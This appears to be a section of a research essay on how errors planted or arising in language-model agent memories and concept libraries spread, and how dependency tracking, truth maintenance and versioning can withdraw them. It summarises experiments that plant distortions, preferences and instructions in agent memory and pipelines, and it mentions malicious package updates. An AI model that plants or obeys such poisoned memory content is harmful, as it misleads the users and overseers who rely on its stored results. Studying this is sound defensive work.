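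Wikipedia editors often correct false statements quickly because of signs other than the wording of the claim. An unregistered user, a missing footnote or a suspicious edit a minute earlier can each be reason enough. The editor who removed Magnus's claim about Foucault after three minutes sent a warning about adding content without a reliable source, but did not mention whether Foucault had really painted the Eiffel Tower. A call that looks up the definition of "confirmed" normally receives only the finished wording, so it would have to detect the fault from the text, as Kumar's raters tried to do.

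Editors can also act on a doubt or discuss it with strangers. Downes, in *How the Professor Who Fooled Wikipedia Got Caught by Reddit*, describes a history course whose students invented stories and tried to fool an online community with them. One class managed to plant a false article on Wikipedia, but Reddit readers exposed a later class's effort within minutes. Part of the explanation Downes quotes is that Wikipedia has a "weak community". The toaster hoax was also exposed on Reddit. A call in a functional tree can consult only its parent and its own subcalls, and it cannot edit the library.

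The test on featured articles shows that model calls have outside knowledge, though some of it comes from Wikipedia. But that test told the model to look for mistakes. A call in the drug review is told to decide whether two papers confirm a claim, so it is unlikely to question the definition it was given. Even if it did, checking facts would not be enough, because no record states what should count as independent confirmation, whereas a historian can look up who invented the toaster.

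## Shared memory in language-model agents

Many language-model agents keep notes between tasks, and these notes work much like a concept library. An agent looks up stored text, relies on it, and writes new text that it or other agents will look up later. Researchers can plant an error in such a store and follow it, which is far easier than reconstructing how a protein label spread over twenty years. Several teams did this in 2026. In most of their systems the error lasted or spread, but in one chain of agents the later agents removed much of what the first got wrong.

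### Where an error can enter

An agent with memory works in a loop. After a conversation or a task, the model writes a short record of it. The system turns the record into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new question arrives, the system computes an embedding q for it and compares this with the embedding m of each record:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

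The model receives the few records with the highest scores and uses them to answer the question. It then writes a new record or merges the new information into an old one. A high score means that a record is about much the same subject as the question, not that it is true or the right sort of evidence.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies memory errors by where they begin. In its example, a user with asthma has a headache and asks whether to take ibuprofen. The store should contain a warning that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms, a remark that a friend took it and felt better, and a rule of thumb about recommending common painkillers. The right-hand column applies the same scheme to the drug review.

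| Where it begins | With ibuprofen | In the drug review |
|---|---|---|
| Writing ("write-time contamination") | The friend's experience becomes "ibuprofen is effective for headaches" | One reviewer's decision to accept two particular papers becomes a rule about all papers with different authors |
| Retrieval ("retrieval-time contamination") | The system finds the friend's story but ranks the asthma warning too low | The system finds the rule about authors but not the guideline on duplicate reports |
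| Use ("composition failure") | The model combines what it has and recommends ibuprofen | The call answers "confirmed" |

Ha and colleagues attribute most failures in use to earlier problems in writing or retrieval. They examined wrong answers on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them. When the conversation did not contain the answer and the system should have said so, 97.7% of the errors began at writing. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% began at retrieval. They attributed each error to the earliest stage that failed, which probably inflates the share for writing.

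Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, used a more direct method on a system that remembers both text and images. For each of 467 wrong answers, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became correct. This traced 394 of the failures to a stage. Retrieval accounted for 34% of those, writing to memory for 18% and merging memories for 10%, so 62% began before the model started to answer. An overseer who inspects only the call that gave a wrong answer will usually miss where the error began.

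### Following a planted error

Jiang and colleagues then planted errors. In a "distortion", an editing model changed a record to give a plausible but wrong value. Since any edit can alter what a model does later, they also ran each dialogue with a harmless edit that only reordered the record's sentences. The system then processed the rest of the dialogue as usual, merging and retrieving records, and answered a question that depended on the edited record.

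After 133 distortions, 45% of the answers were wrong, compared with 2% after the harmless edits, a difference of 43 points. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted an altered record as evidence. Leaving a fact out did less damage, raising failures by 25 points. In one such case, the original conversation included the claim that a warehouse near an airport could cut lead times by 20–40%, and the edit replaced the figure with "a significant amount". The system repeated that phrase in its answer and, on reflection, judged that the record supported it.

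The effect of a distortion depended heavily on whether the system had the fact from anywhere else:

| | Wrong after the distortion | Wrong after the harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| No other evidence for the fact | 71% | 3% |
| Another record or image still supports it | 12% | 2% |

A definition in a concept library will usually be in the first row, and storing a second copy of it would not help.

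Jiang and colleagues also had the model diagnose its own failures by working backwards from the answer. When it was not told that the answer was wrong, it found no fault in two-thirds of the distortions. When it was told, it mostly attributed the error to its own reasoning, because the record it had cited seemed to support the answer. Readers who followed the footnote about Brazilian aardvarks likewise found a source that seemed to support the claim. On a larger set of ordinary questions, applying the procedure to every answer corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of the 1,244 right ones. Jiang and colleagues think that finding an error repeated consistently throughout a memory will probably require a signal from outside that memory.

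### Reading an error and writing it again

An error propagates when a model call reads it and acts on it. It reproduces when the resulting work is used to write a new entry that contains the same error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) makes this distinction for agents that draw general rules from their own past attempts.

Suppose model calls complete fifty drug reviews using the faulty definition of "confirmed", and a model then reads the logs to write a guide for new reviewers. It finds articles and textbook chapters repeatedly counted as independent, so it advises reviewers to find "two publications by different teams". If someone later deletes the original definition, the error remains in the guide and in the fifty logs, from which another model could derive it again. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a rule doesn't remove the rules derived from it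 or the records of work done under it.

They write the chance that one round of rule-writing reproduces a flaw in this way as a product:

q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model's source material includes work done with a flawed rule available, α is the chance that the new rule is then flawed too, and η is the chance that the system stores the new rule. If these were 50%, 40% and 90%, the chance of storing a new flawed rule this way would be 18%. Reviewing new entries lowers η, and keeping suspect logs out of the source material lowers q. Wang and colleagues propose setting η to zero. Their agent stores only its past attempts and their outcomes, writes rules for each task as needed, and discards them afterwards.

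This design was compared with one that kept the rules. The agents practised for ten rounds on simulated household chores or online shopping and then attempted new tasks.

| Model and task | Success with rules discarded | Success with rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

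Keeping the rules did harm in every case, and much more to the weaker model. The rules weren't necessarily wrong, since a rule that suited one task may not suit the next, just as alignment software that worked on Ariane 4 didn't suit Ariane 5. For an agent that relied on stored rules, having a stronger model, GPT-5.5, vet each new rule raised success at shopping from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues gave the vetted rules to the agent that normally discards its rules, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

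The evidence for reproduction itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it was retrieved than on tasks where it was not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But difficult tasks alone could produce this pattern, because poor results on them would get both the old rule and the new one flagged. Wang and colleagues accept that the association does not establish a cause.

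In another small test, an agent received deliberately wrong instructions for 30 tasks that involved using apps. It completed 20% of them, compared with 23% without instructions and 40% with correct ones. The agent therefore completed about one fewer task with wrong instructions than with none, and most of the gap between wrong and correct instructions came from missing the benefit of the correct ones. An agent using an app can presumably often see that an instruction has failed, but a call that applies the faulty definition of "confirmed" gets no such sign.

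### Repairing the store or the conversation

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how much of an error's effect comes through the memory and how much comes through the earlier conversation. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns, in which the assistant made a false statement at the third turn. The statement could affect later turns because the system stored it, or because the user's next question took it for granted. To separate these two routes, the researchers made four versions of each conversation, giving the memory and a simulated user either the false statement or a correct one in every combination.

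The error soon faded from the assistant's ordinary replies. One turn later, it raised the share of replies containing the false statement by 58 percentage points in one small model and 64 in another. After twelve turns, the increases were 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the memory, where a direct question could still bring it out, so anyone monitoring only the replies might have thought it was gone.

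How long the error lasted also depended on the memory's design. It gradually faded in a system that kept rewriting its memory but persisted in one that stored each exchange as a separate entry. A concept library is more like the second system. Constant rewriting is an unattractive remedy because it would presumably erode correct definitions too.

Xiao and colleagues then tried to undo the error's effects shortly after it occurred. The table shows how much more often the model repeated the false statement when asked about it directly, compared with a conversation that never contained the error.

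| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | |
| The conversation | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| The memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Xiao and colleagues tested these repairs on one model with one type of memory, so the exact proportions may not carry over. The result supports correcting the store first, but that is not enough, because some of the error survived in what the assistant and the user had already said. A drug review might well retain more of the error, because many parent calls will have built on "confirmed" replies by the time anyone corrects the definition. Xiao and colleagues could restore both the store and the conversation almost perfectly because they had a clean copy of everything. An overseer without one would need a dependency record, which lists the entries and results each conclusion rests on.

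### Two chains with opposite results

Errors can also pass directly from one agent to the next. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, by a different Wang (2026), describes a pipeline of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Over 100 runs without added protection, the share contaminated by planted content rose from 40% to 75% along the pipeline, despite the validator at the end. If the agents had only passed on what they received, the share would presumably have stayed at 40%, so later agents seem to have taken up planted content that earlier ones had ignored.

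Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite. They asked chains of two or three models about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. They split the answers into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support from reference facts and a model judge. Across 250 three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

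Part of this improvement came from agents deleting claims rather than correcting them. Jamshidi and colleagues followed claims from one agent to the next and classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened and 11% as deleted. Another 21% were errors that the next agent preserved, and 7% were errors that it made worse. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the headline gain also came from changing models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always answered third. LLaMA-3-70B may make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3. A further experiment varied the order, which allows a fairer comparison. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, while a single agent, apparently also GPT-5.3, scored about 0.417. Accuracy was almost the same in all three cases. This suggests that the chains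 did correct errors, though the gain is a little over half the headline figure.

### Why some chains correct errors and others keep them

Jamshidi and colleagues' models had evidence of their own. Each had learned about photosynthesis in training and could compare the previous answer with what it knew. Models from different companies share many errors, but evidently not all of them. The other experiments also suggest that separate evidence matters. Another record of the same fact cut the damage from Jiang and colleagues' distortions from 68 points to 10. Wang told Llama-3.1-8B that the capital of France was Lyon, and it corrected the claim every time. When Wang instead planted a preference, such as always recommending Python, or an instruction to include a certain phrase, the model still complied ten turns later in every trial. It had no knowledge that contradicted the preference. (Two other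 models accepted false facts and went on repeating them, so relevant knowledge is no guarantee.)

The definition of "independently confirmed" is more like an instruction than a factual claim. A model may have learned that duplicate publication exists, but the agency has the right to define "confirmed" for its own review, so there is little reason for a model call to override the entry.

It probably also matters whether an agent receives text as a draft or as an established fact. Jamshidi and colleagues asked each agent for a new answer, so the earlier answers served as drafts to improve. Jiang and colleagues' system presented its records as the evidence for an answer. Wang's tests of different checks fit this explanation. When models reviewed their own output in the same conversation, the change in contamination ranged from a 45% fall to a 14% rise. When a separate call checked the output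 without the contaminated conversation, contamination fell by 20% to 79% in eight models, with a median fall of 36.5%. In the drug review, however, a separate call would still look up the same definition.

Storage can lead agents to treat a draft as fact. Jamshidi and colleagues' chains ended after a few answers, and each new chain began with a new question, so surviving errors went no further. If the system had stored each final answer for later use, other agents would have retrieved those errors as evidence. Storage can also hide where a choice came from. In Wang's example, one agent registers a date-formatting tool that uses its preferred format. A second agent later calls the tool by name, expects another format and misreads the dates. The log records only a successful call, much as nothing in the files for Mars Climate Orbiter indicated that their numbers were in the wrong unit.

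This explanation is provisional because the evidence for each part comes from a different system. A better test would be to run one chain several times on the same questions, changing only whether the agents have separate evidence, whether the prompt calls the earlier text a draft, and whether the system stores the result.

### From a few readers to thousands

These experiments involved one agent or a short chain, so they measured an error's effect on a few readers, not how often thousands would fail together. If a thousand calls all needed the same distorted record and behaved like Jiang and colleagues' system, about 450 would answer wrongly instead of 20. About 710 would if they had no other evidence, and in either case nearly all the wrong answers would cite that record.

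The planted errors were also selected. Jiang and colleagues used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the edit, and they rejected edits that did not read like ordinary records or did not change the answer when the model was given only the edited records. Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the false statement had reached the memory. This selection is sensible for studying what an error does once it is in memory, but it does not measure how often errors get there. Jiang and colleagues also planted only one error at a time, but a real library may contain several faulty entries that reinforce one another.

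Most of the models that read the planted records were small. Stronger models may notice more, but Wang's results give only limited support for this. Across 20 models, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, took up planted content 20% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 100% of the time, and a model with a trillion parameters 50% of the time. Only seven of the models went through matched tests, though, which is too few to rule out a benefit from size.

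Having many readers could also help. If each call independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing and reporting a fault, a thousand calls would produce at least one report 63% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. It would be zero if calls could return only "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

A concept library that model calls cannot edit would also block the most direct way for an error to reproduce, although the error could return if someone drafts a new entry from the logs of old reviews. Repair might be harder than in the experiments, where Jiang and colleagues' system could rewrite a bad record from the original conversation, which still contained the right value. A faulty definition may have been wrong from the first draft, leaving no earlier correct text to restore.

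## Tracking dependencies so that a bad entry can be withdrawn

Replacing a faulty definition affects later calls but leaves the results of earlier calls unchanged. In the 25-call version of the drug review, the faulty entry produced thirteen wrong results, including the verdict. If someone corrects the entry a day later, all thirteen are still in the store, and anyone who looks up the verdict still reads "safe". These results aren't marked as stale, just as Wikipedia articles often cite a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction.

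Retracting an entry means withdrawing it together with the derived results that no longer have support. The hard part is identifying those results. Deleting everything that relied on the entry would remove too much, because some of those conclusions also have other support.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that keeps this kind of record for another program that does the reasoning. Each time the reasoning program draws a conclusion, it reports which statements the conclusion came from, and the truth maintenance system stores that report as a justification. The system only works out which statements currently have support, without interpreting them.

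*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Doyle's system, which labels each statement IN (believed) or OUT (not believed). OUT means only that the system has no good reason to believe the statement, not that the statement is false. A simple justification lists the statements that must be IN and those that must be OUT. It is valid if every statement listed has the required label, and a statement is IN if it has a valid justification. The OUT list allows for defaults, so a review can, for example, rely on an entry as long as nobody has given a reason to think it faulty.

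Here is the system at work on five statements from the drug review:

| Name | Statement | Justifications | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The entry for "confirmed" counts copies as separate sources | None at first | OUT | IN |
| Entry | The entry is sound | Fault is OUT | IN | OUT |
| Liver | The drug does not harm the liver | Entry is IN | IN | OUT |
| Heart | The drug does not interact with heart medicines | Entry is IN; or a trial tested the combination directly | IN | IN |
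| Verdict | The drug is safe to prescribe | Liver and Heart are both IN | IN | OUT |

The justification from the heart trial has two empty lists, so it is always valid. This is how the system represents a premise.

At first nobody has noticed the fault. Then an inspector finds that two "independent" sources copied one report, and records this as a justification for Fault. The system relabels the statements in turn:

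1. Fault becomes IN.
2. Entry needed Fault to be OUT, so it loses its only justification and becomes OUT.
3. Liver rested on Entry alone, so it becomes OUT too.
4. Heart loses one justification, but the trial still supports it, so it stays IN.
5. Verdict needed both Liver and Heart, so it becomes OUT.

The agency no longer has grounds for calling the drug safe, but this doesn't give it grounds for calling the drug dangerous. Nobody had to rerun a call or remember which results had used the entry. If Fault later lost its support, Entry, Liver and Verdict would become IN again without anyone repeating the work.

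Now suppose that, before the inspection, a later call had looked into the liver question again, found the agency's published verdict and cited it as evidence. Liver then has another justification, that Verdict is IN. When Entry becomes OUT, Liver and Verdict could both stay IN without breaking any rule described so far, since each has a valid justification that includes the other. But nothing outside the loop supports Liver. Checking the justifications one at a time would not reveal this, so Doyle's system also requires well-founded support, meaning that a statement can't help justify itself, even through a long chain. Liver and Verdict fail this requirement and become OUT. The name "Brazilian aardvark" had the same kind of circular support on Wikipedia.

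The system can also work backwards from a contradiction. Suppose a hospital reports a clear case of liver damage from the drug, and the reasoning program marks this as incompatible with Liver. The system traces Liver back to the defaults behind it and withdraws one of them. Here the only default is that the entry is sound, so the system labels Fault IN and the rest follows as before. This could help to catch a faulty entry, but the system can trace a contradiction only to assumptions that someone has recorded. If the cause was a call that misread a list of authors, and nobody had recorded the assumption that the call read the list correctly, the system would mark a sound entry as faulty.

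### Labels that list assumptions

Doyle's system maintains one set of beliefs at a time, which makes it awkward to compare what follows if the entry is sound with what follows if it is not. De Kleer's alternative stores each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Each set is called an environment, and the list of a statement's environments is called its label.

Let A be the assumption that the entry is sound and B the assumption that the heart trial was sound. Liver has the label {A}, because it depends only on A. Heart holds under either assumption, so its label lists two environments, {A} and {B}. Verdict requires both Liver and Heart, so the system combines Liver's environment with each of Heart's, which gives {A} and {A, B}. It then drops {A, B}, because A alone is enough.

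De Kleer required every label to be:

- consistent, so that no environment leads to a contradiction
- sound, so that the statement really follows from each environment listed
- complete, so that any other consistent environment that supports the statement contains one of those listed
- minimal, so that no listed environment contains another

An overseer can use these labels to see in advance what withdrawing the entry would do. Heart would keep its support because it has an environment without A, while Liver and Verdict would lose theirs. To withdraw the entry, the overseer declares A contradictory, and the system removes every environment that contains it. De Kleer considered this the only reasonable way to retract a justification, because removing one directly can require recomputing every label in the system. Circular support needs no separate rule, because any environment passed from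 Liver to Verdict and back either matches or contains one that Liver already has, so Liver's label doesn't change.

The drawback is that n assumptions allow 2ⁿ possible environments, and in the worst case the system has to consider them all. Suppose a verdict needs 20 claims, and each claim holds under either of two separate assumptions. The verdict's label then lists 2²⁰ (1,048,576) environments, although there are only 41 justifications behind them. De Kleer thought such cases were hard to construct, because contradictions among a few assumptions usually rule out most combinations, and he considered the method practical with 1,000 assumptions. But a careful drug review would try to give each claim more than one independent source of support, which makes labels grow in this way.

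An overseer who only wants to withdraw one entry can have a program start from that entry and follow the stored links to everything that depends on it. This does not require complete labels.

### When the announcement names only the source

Doyle and de Kleer could assume that the reasoning program reported its justifications, but language-model agents usually store a conclusion without its reasons. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the consequences in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), using simulated assistants that publish items such as software libraries and datasets. An assistant should publish an item only if it passes verification, which requires everything it depends on to pass too. For instance, a library might depend on a model, and the model on a signing key. Each check uses resources, so the assistant saves the results for later.

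Some sessions later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key, but does not mention the model or the library. When the user asks the assistant to publish the library, the assistant's memory still records that the library passed, which was true when the assistant wrote it. In the drug review, a notice that the entry for "confirmed" is faulty would likewise not mention the liver.

An assistant with a memory of separate facts published 844 of the 1,364 items (62%) whose failure lay upstream. The rate rose from 55% when the failure was one step away to 71% when it was three or more steps away. Usually the assistant had no record of the upstream failure in view. When it then relied on a stored pass without checking, it published 645 of 657 failing items. Even with the record in view, it published 199 of 318.

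The remedy, called Tether, adds a field to each stored result that lists the exact versions of the items it depends on. A model fills in this field when it stores the result, because it usually has the information it needs then. Whenever the assistant consults its memory, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If any item that a result depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the assistant sees the result as unsettled and can check it again.

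| Method | Failing items published when the failure lay upstream | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of separate facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| Withdraw every passing result after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Check everything | 0% | 1.00 |

Withdrawing every result was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. It needs no dependency record, so there is no record to get wrong, and it may well be the better choice for a library whose entries rarely change. If corrections arrive every week, though, it is almost the same as storing no results.

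Wang and colleagues also tested other uses of the same links. When the assistant received the upstream records and had to draw its own conclusions, it published 2.6% of the failing items. When the system permanently overwrote withdrawn results, the figure was 2.0%, because later model calls treated the overwritten values as reported results and left more real failures marked as passing. Tether therefore leaves the stored result unchanged and recomputes its status each time it is read.

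### Links that nobody recorded

In the main experiment, users stated what an item depended on in the same message that asked for verification. When they stated it in an earlier session, Tether recorded 84% of the links and its rate of unsafe publication rose to 9.4%. When they stated it afterwards, Tether recorded 66% of the links and the rate rose to 22.1%. The assistant published one of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Withdrawing everything remained safe because it did not use the links.

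Missing links matter more in long chains, much as copying errors did in the protein databases. Suppose 5% of links are missing at random. A chain of three links, such as the one from the definition of "confirmed" to a check, then to an organ result and then to the verdict, has a 14% chance of missing at least one. For a chain of ten links, the chance is 40%.

The system also has to record the failure itself. In a replay of 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language, when users mentioned an advisory only in passing, the models mostly failed to mark the affected versions. The assistant then published about two-thirds of the directly affected items, with or without Tether. This is probably less of a risk for a concept library, where withdrawing an entry would normally be deliberate. A greater worry is that the experiments always stated dependencies outright, so they did not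 test whether a model could infer them.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, tried to recover unstated dependencies between statements. Their system, StateGraph, looks for pairs of statements that might be connected and has a model judge whether one would still hold if the other were no longer true and all other evidence stayed the same. A plan to meet at 3 p.m. on Friday no longer holds if the user will be on a plane then, although the news of the flight doesn't refer to the meeting. Two facts about the same meeting might not depend on each other.

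Like Doyle's system, StateGraph keeps a conclusion that has independent support and doesn't count circular support. Tether is cruder because it withdraws a result if anything on the result's list fails. It would withdraw Heart if the list included the entry, despite the separate trial. On 50 test cases, StateGraph scored higher than a reimplemented rival system at identifying affected conclusions, by 6.9 percentage points for those one step from the change and by 26.0 points for those three or more steps away. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the researchers wrote the cases themselves.

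### Degrees of doubt

A conclusion that has lost some of its support may still be worth consulting. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use four states instead of IN and OUT:

| State | Meaning | In the drug review |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Usable for current questions | The heart trial's result |
| Needs verification | Rests on something that has changed | "Independent sources confirm that the drug does not harm the liver" |
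| Historical only | Mainly useful for questions about the past | The decision to approve the drug |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | The old definition of "confirmed" |

A record's state affects how highly it ranks when the agent searches its memory, with active records ranking higher for questions about the present and old ones for questions about the past. PACMI, which keeps the old text, answered all the historical questions correctly, while a system that rewrote its records in place answered only 42% of them correctly. An agency that has to explain why it approved a drug will need the definition it used at the time, even if that definition was a bad one.

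The evidence for following dependencies is weaker here. Over 300 questions, PACMI gave 3 wrong answers with cascading (passing doubt on to dependent records) and 11 without it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0574). One reason is that each case contained only six earlier memories and the model nearly always had the new evidence in view, so it could often work out the consequences itself. It would be much less likely to do so in a library with thousands of derived results.

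PACMI also received its dependency links from the people who built the test, so the experiment measures what a system can do with correct links but doesn't test whether it could produce them. When several paths lead to a record, PACMI keeps the most doubtful state, so Heart would be marked for verification even if it had a second justification. The test cases did not include this situation.

The papers on Tether, StateGraph and PACMI broadly support tracking dependencies, but all three have the same first author, Yiqi Wang. They are therefore weaker evidence than similar results from three unrelated groups would be.

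### Detecting a change and repairing the result

Once a system has withdrawn a result, something has to replace it. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this step separately, and some of its tests involve changed definitions. In one, an assistant keeps a list of a person's "important contacts", defined as anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. When the person changes the definition, the calendar stays the same, so a memory that updates only when new records arrive will keep the old list.

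Let m be the share of changed items that the system fails to notice, r the share of re-derived items that are right, and a the share of the unnoticed items that are right anyway. The overall accuracy on changed items is

(1 − m)r + ma

Accuracy is a with no detection and r with perfect detection, so perfect detection changes accuracy by r − a. In one comparison, a memory that detected none of the new definitions gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. A memory that detected nearly all of them and had the model derive the values again was right for 6.7%. Detection did not improve accuracy because most of the model's new values were also wrong.

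The four open-weight models in the study re-derived at most 25% of the changed definition-based values correctly, compared with at least 91% for exact code. Programs that the models wrote closed most of the gap, and a Claude model that could see all the relevant records came close to exact code. Small models and incomplete evidence therefore seem to be the main obstacles. In the drug review, neither a better model nor a program would help where papers omit the details that reveal shared data.

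Xu and colleagues found that tracking only the records a result cites caught every changed definition but missed new records that should have affected the result. For example, a list of important contacts cites meetings with the people on it, so it has no link to a new meeting that should add someone else. In the drug review, a "confirmed" reply may cite an article and a textbook chapter. If a trial registry later shows that both describe the same patients, the reply has no link to the registry. Doyle's OUT list could include the condition "someone has shown that the sources share data", but a person or program would first have to identify it.

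It also matters whether anyone states what a change replaces. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that leaves a team and returns with old notes after the others have changed the plan. When updates explicitly replaced old information, their system had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. When a change undermined other information without explicitly replacing it, as when a new destination makes a train recommendation useless, the system beat the best simpler method by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points, depending on the model. With two of the three models, it was still right only a little over half the time in these cases.

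In a smaller test, accuracy fell from 73% to 43% as the agent was away for longer. A different system, which revised its notes as each change arrived, did better overall (81% against 59%) but used four times as many tokens. These results favour tracing a faulty entry's effects soon after someone finds it, before many other changes accumulate.

### Influence without a citation

Even a complete record of citations would miss some of a definition's effects, such as its influence on which questions are asked. The drug review's entry defines confirmation by counting the sources that state a claim. A call that uses this entry naturally generates the question "Which sources state that the drug does not damage the liver?" With a better definition, the question might have been which trials measured liver damage and what they found. A second call returns an accurate list of sources without opening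 the entry, so its dependency record contains only those sources.

When someone withdraws the entry, the system finds the "confirmed" replies and runs those checks again, now with a good definition. But the list of sources has no link to the entry, so the new checks start from the same one-sided list. That list leaves out every trial that found liver damage, because the original question was limited to sources that reported none.

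A bad entry's influence is even harder to trace when it keeps a question from being asked. Many "confirmed" replies might lead the top call to skip searching hospital records. The skipped search would leave no stored result to withdraw, and correcting the entry would not by itself trigger the search. Distillation can also carry the entry's influence into a model's weights, which a dependency record doesn't cover.

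One partial remedy is to record every entry shown to a call, whether or not the call cited it, and have each subquestion inherit its parent's entries. Ordinary software could do this without relying on a model's account of its own reasoning. The list of sources would then be linked to the definition of "confirmed". But if the top call had been shown the definition, every result in the tree would inherit the link, and withdrawing the entry would withdraw the whole review. This is safe but wasteful, and the 32% from the Tether experiment is only a rough guide to the waste, because that figure depends on how many results the failure left untouched.

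An overseer could instead rerun a sample of parent calls with the corrected entry and compare the subquestions they produce. If the correction would change the subquestions in one parent call in ten, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such call 88% of the time. The overseer would also need to rerun the same calls with the old entry, since a model's wording may vary between runs even with the same definitions.

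## Versions, review and testing of entries

Withdrawing a faulty entry takes a lot of work once many calls have used it, and a search of the records can miss some of its effects. Stopping the entry earlier usually takes less work, but each available check catches only some kinds of fault.

Suppose someone proposes a new definition of "confirmed" for the drug review. The library can keep the proposal out of use until somebody approves it, as some Wikipedia editions do with newcomers' edits. The table lists one possible check for each stage from there.

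| Stage | Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The writer states the conditions of use, the reason for the rule and any interest in the result | Manipulated, if the interest is on record | Wrong, if the reason sounds plausible |
| Admission | Several readers apply the entry to cases with known answers | Wrong, ambiguous | Manipulated so as to fail only in rare cases |
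| Release | A few reviews use the new version while the rest keep the old one | Wrong or ambiguous, if the fault shows often | Any fault that gives believable answers |
| Use | A program tests whether the stated conditions still hold | Outdated | Wrong from the start |
| Revision | Someone compares old and new answers case by case | Any fault that the edit introduced | Faults in both versions |
| Retirement | The dependency record leads to the results that used the entry | None, but it limits the damage from a known fault | Any fault that nobody has found |

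Reading an entry and running it reveal different problems. Much of the recent evidence concerns "skills", files of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task calls for them. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) points out that a reader can see that two statements in a skill name different versions of the same software, but can't tell whether the conflict will affect the agent's work.

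Running tasks with and without an entry also helps show whether the library needs it. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), such a test of 98 skills found no detectable effect for 92, a benefit for four and harm for two. The test may have missed small effects, but an entry with no benefit can still contain a fault, so leaving it out is a reasonable default.

### Pinned versions and the latest version

When editors release a new version of an entry, a call can keep its pinned version or switch to the latest. If every call switches, both repairs and new mistakes reach the whole tree at once. Calls that stay pinned remain consistent with one another but keep using a definition that the editors may know to be faulty.

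Switching versions midway can also cause errors that neither version would cause alone. Suppose that in version 1 of the drug review's procedure, search calls remove repeat reports, so checking calls only need to compare authors. In version 2, search calls return every report and checking calls look for shared data.

| Search call uses | Checking call uses | Who catches copied reports |
|---|---|---|
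| Version 1 | Version 1 | The search call |
| Version 2 | Version 2 | The checking call |
| Version 1 | Version 2 | Both |
| Version 2 | Version 1 | Neither |

In the last case, the search call returns both the review article and the textbook chapter, as version 2 requires. The checking call finds no author in common between the two sources and returns "confirmed", as version 1 requires. The parent must not combine these answers, but their wording does not show this.

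Each reply should therefore carry the version numbers of the entries behind it, so that the parent can reject a mixture of versions. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) similarly names the exact version of the skill library that its runs read, and identifies three early runs that read another version, in which three scripts differed.

Entries also depend on one another. *Skilldex* (2026) warns that the vocabularies of related skills can diverge unnoticed if people install the skills separately. Pinning the definition of "confirmed" helps little if that definition relies on a definition of "source" that can still change.

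*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates in npm, a registry of more than three million JavaScript packages. Developers can pin the packages they use directly to fixed versions, but usually not the packages those depend on. For projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, pinning the direct ones did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could even increase it, because of how npm chooses versions. Coordinated pinning in 100 important packages cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%, and could cut it by up to 75% if packages could pass on their complete set of pinned versions. A concept library can do this from the start by pinning a snapshot of all its entries together.

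But people forget to update pinned versions. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, traced skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects, where a copy behaves much like a pinned version. Of 1,295 copies that nobody had edited, 40.2% had missed at least one later update to the original. Some of those updates may have been trivial, but an agent will follow outdated instructions that a person might recognise and ignore.

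A sensible compromise is to pin each drug review to one snapshot and start new reviews on the latest snapshot. If editors find a serious fault, they can stop and restart the affected reviews. Restarting loses little work if a review takes an hour, but a review that takes a month would need planned points at which all its calls change version together.

### Releasing a new version in stages

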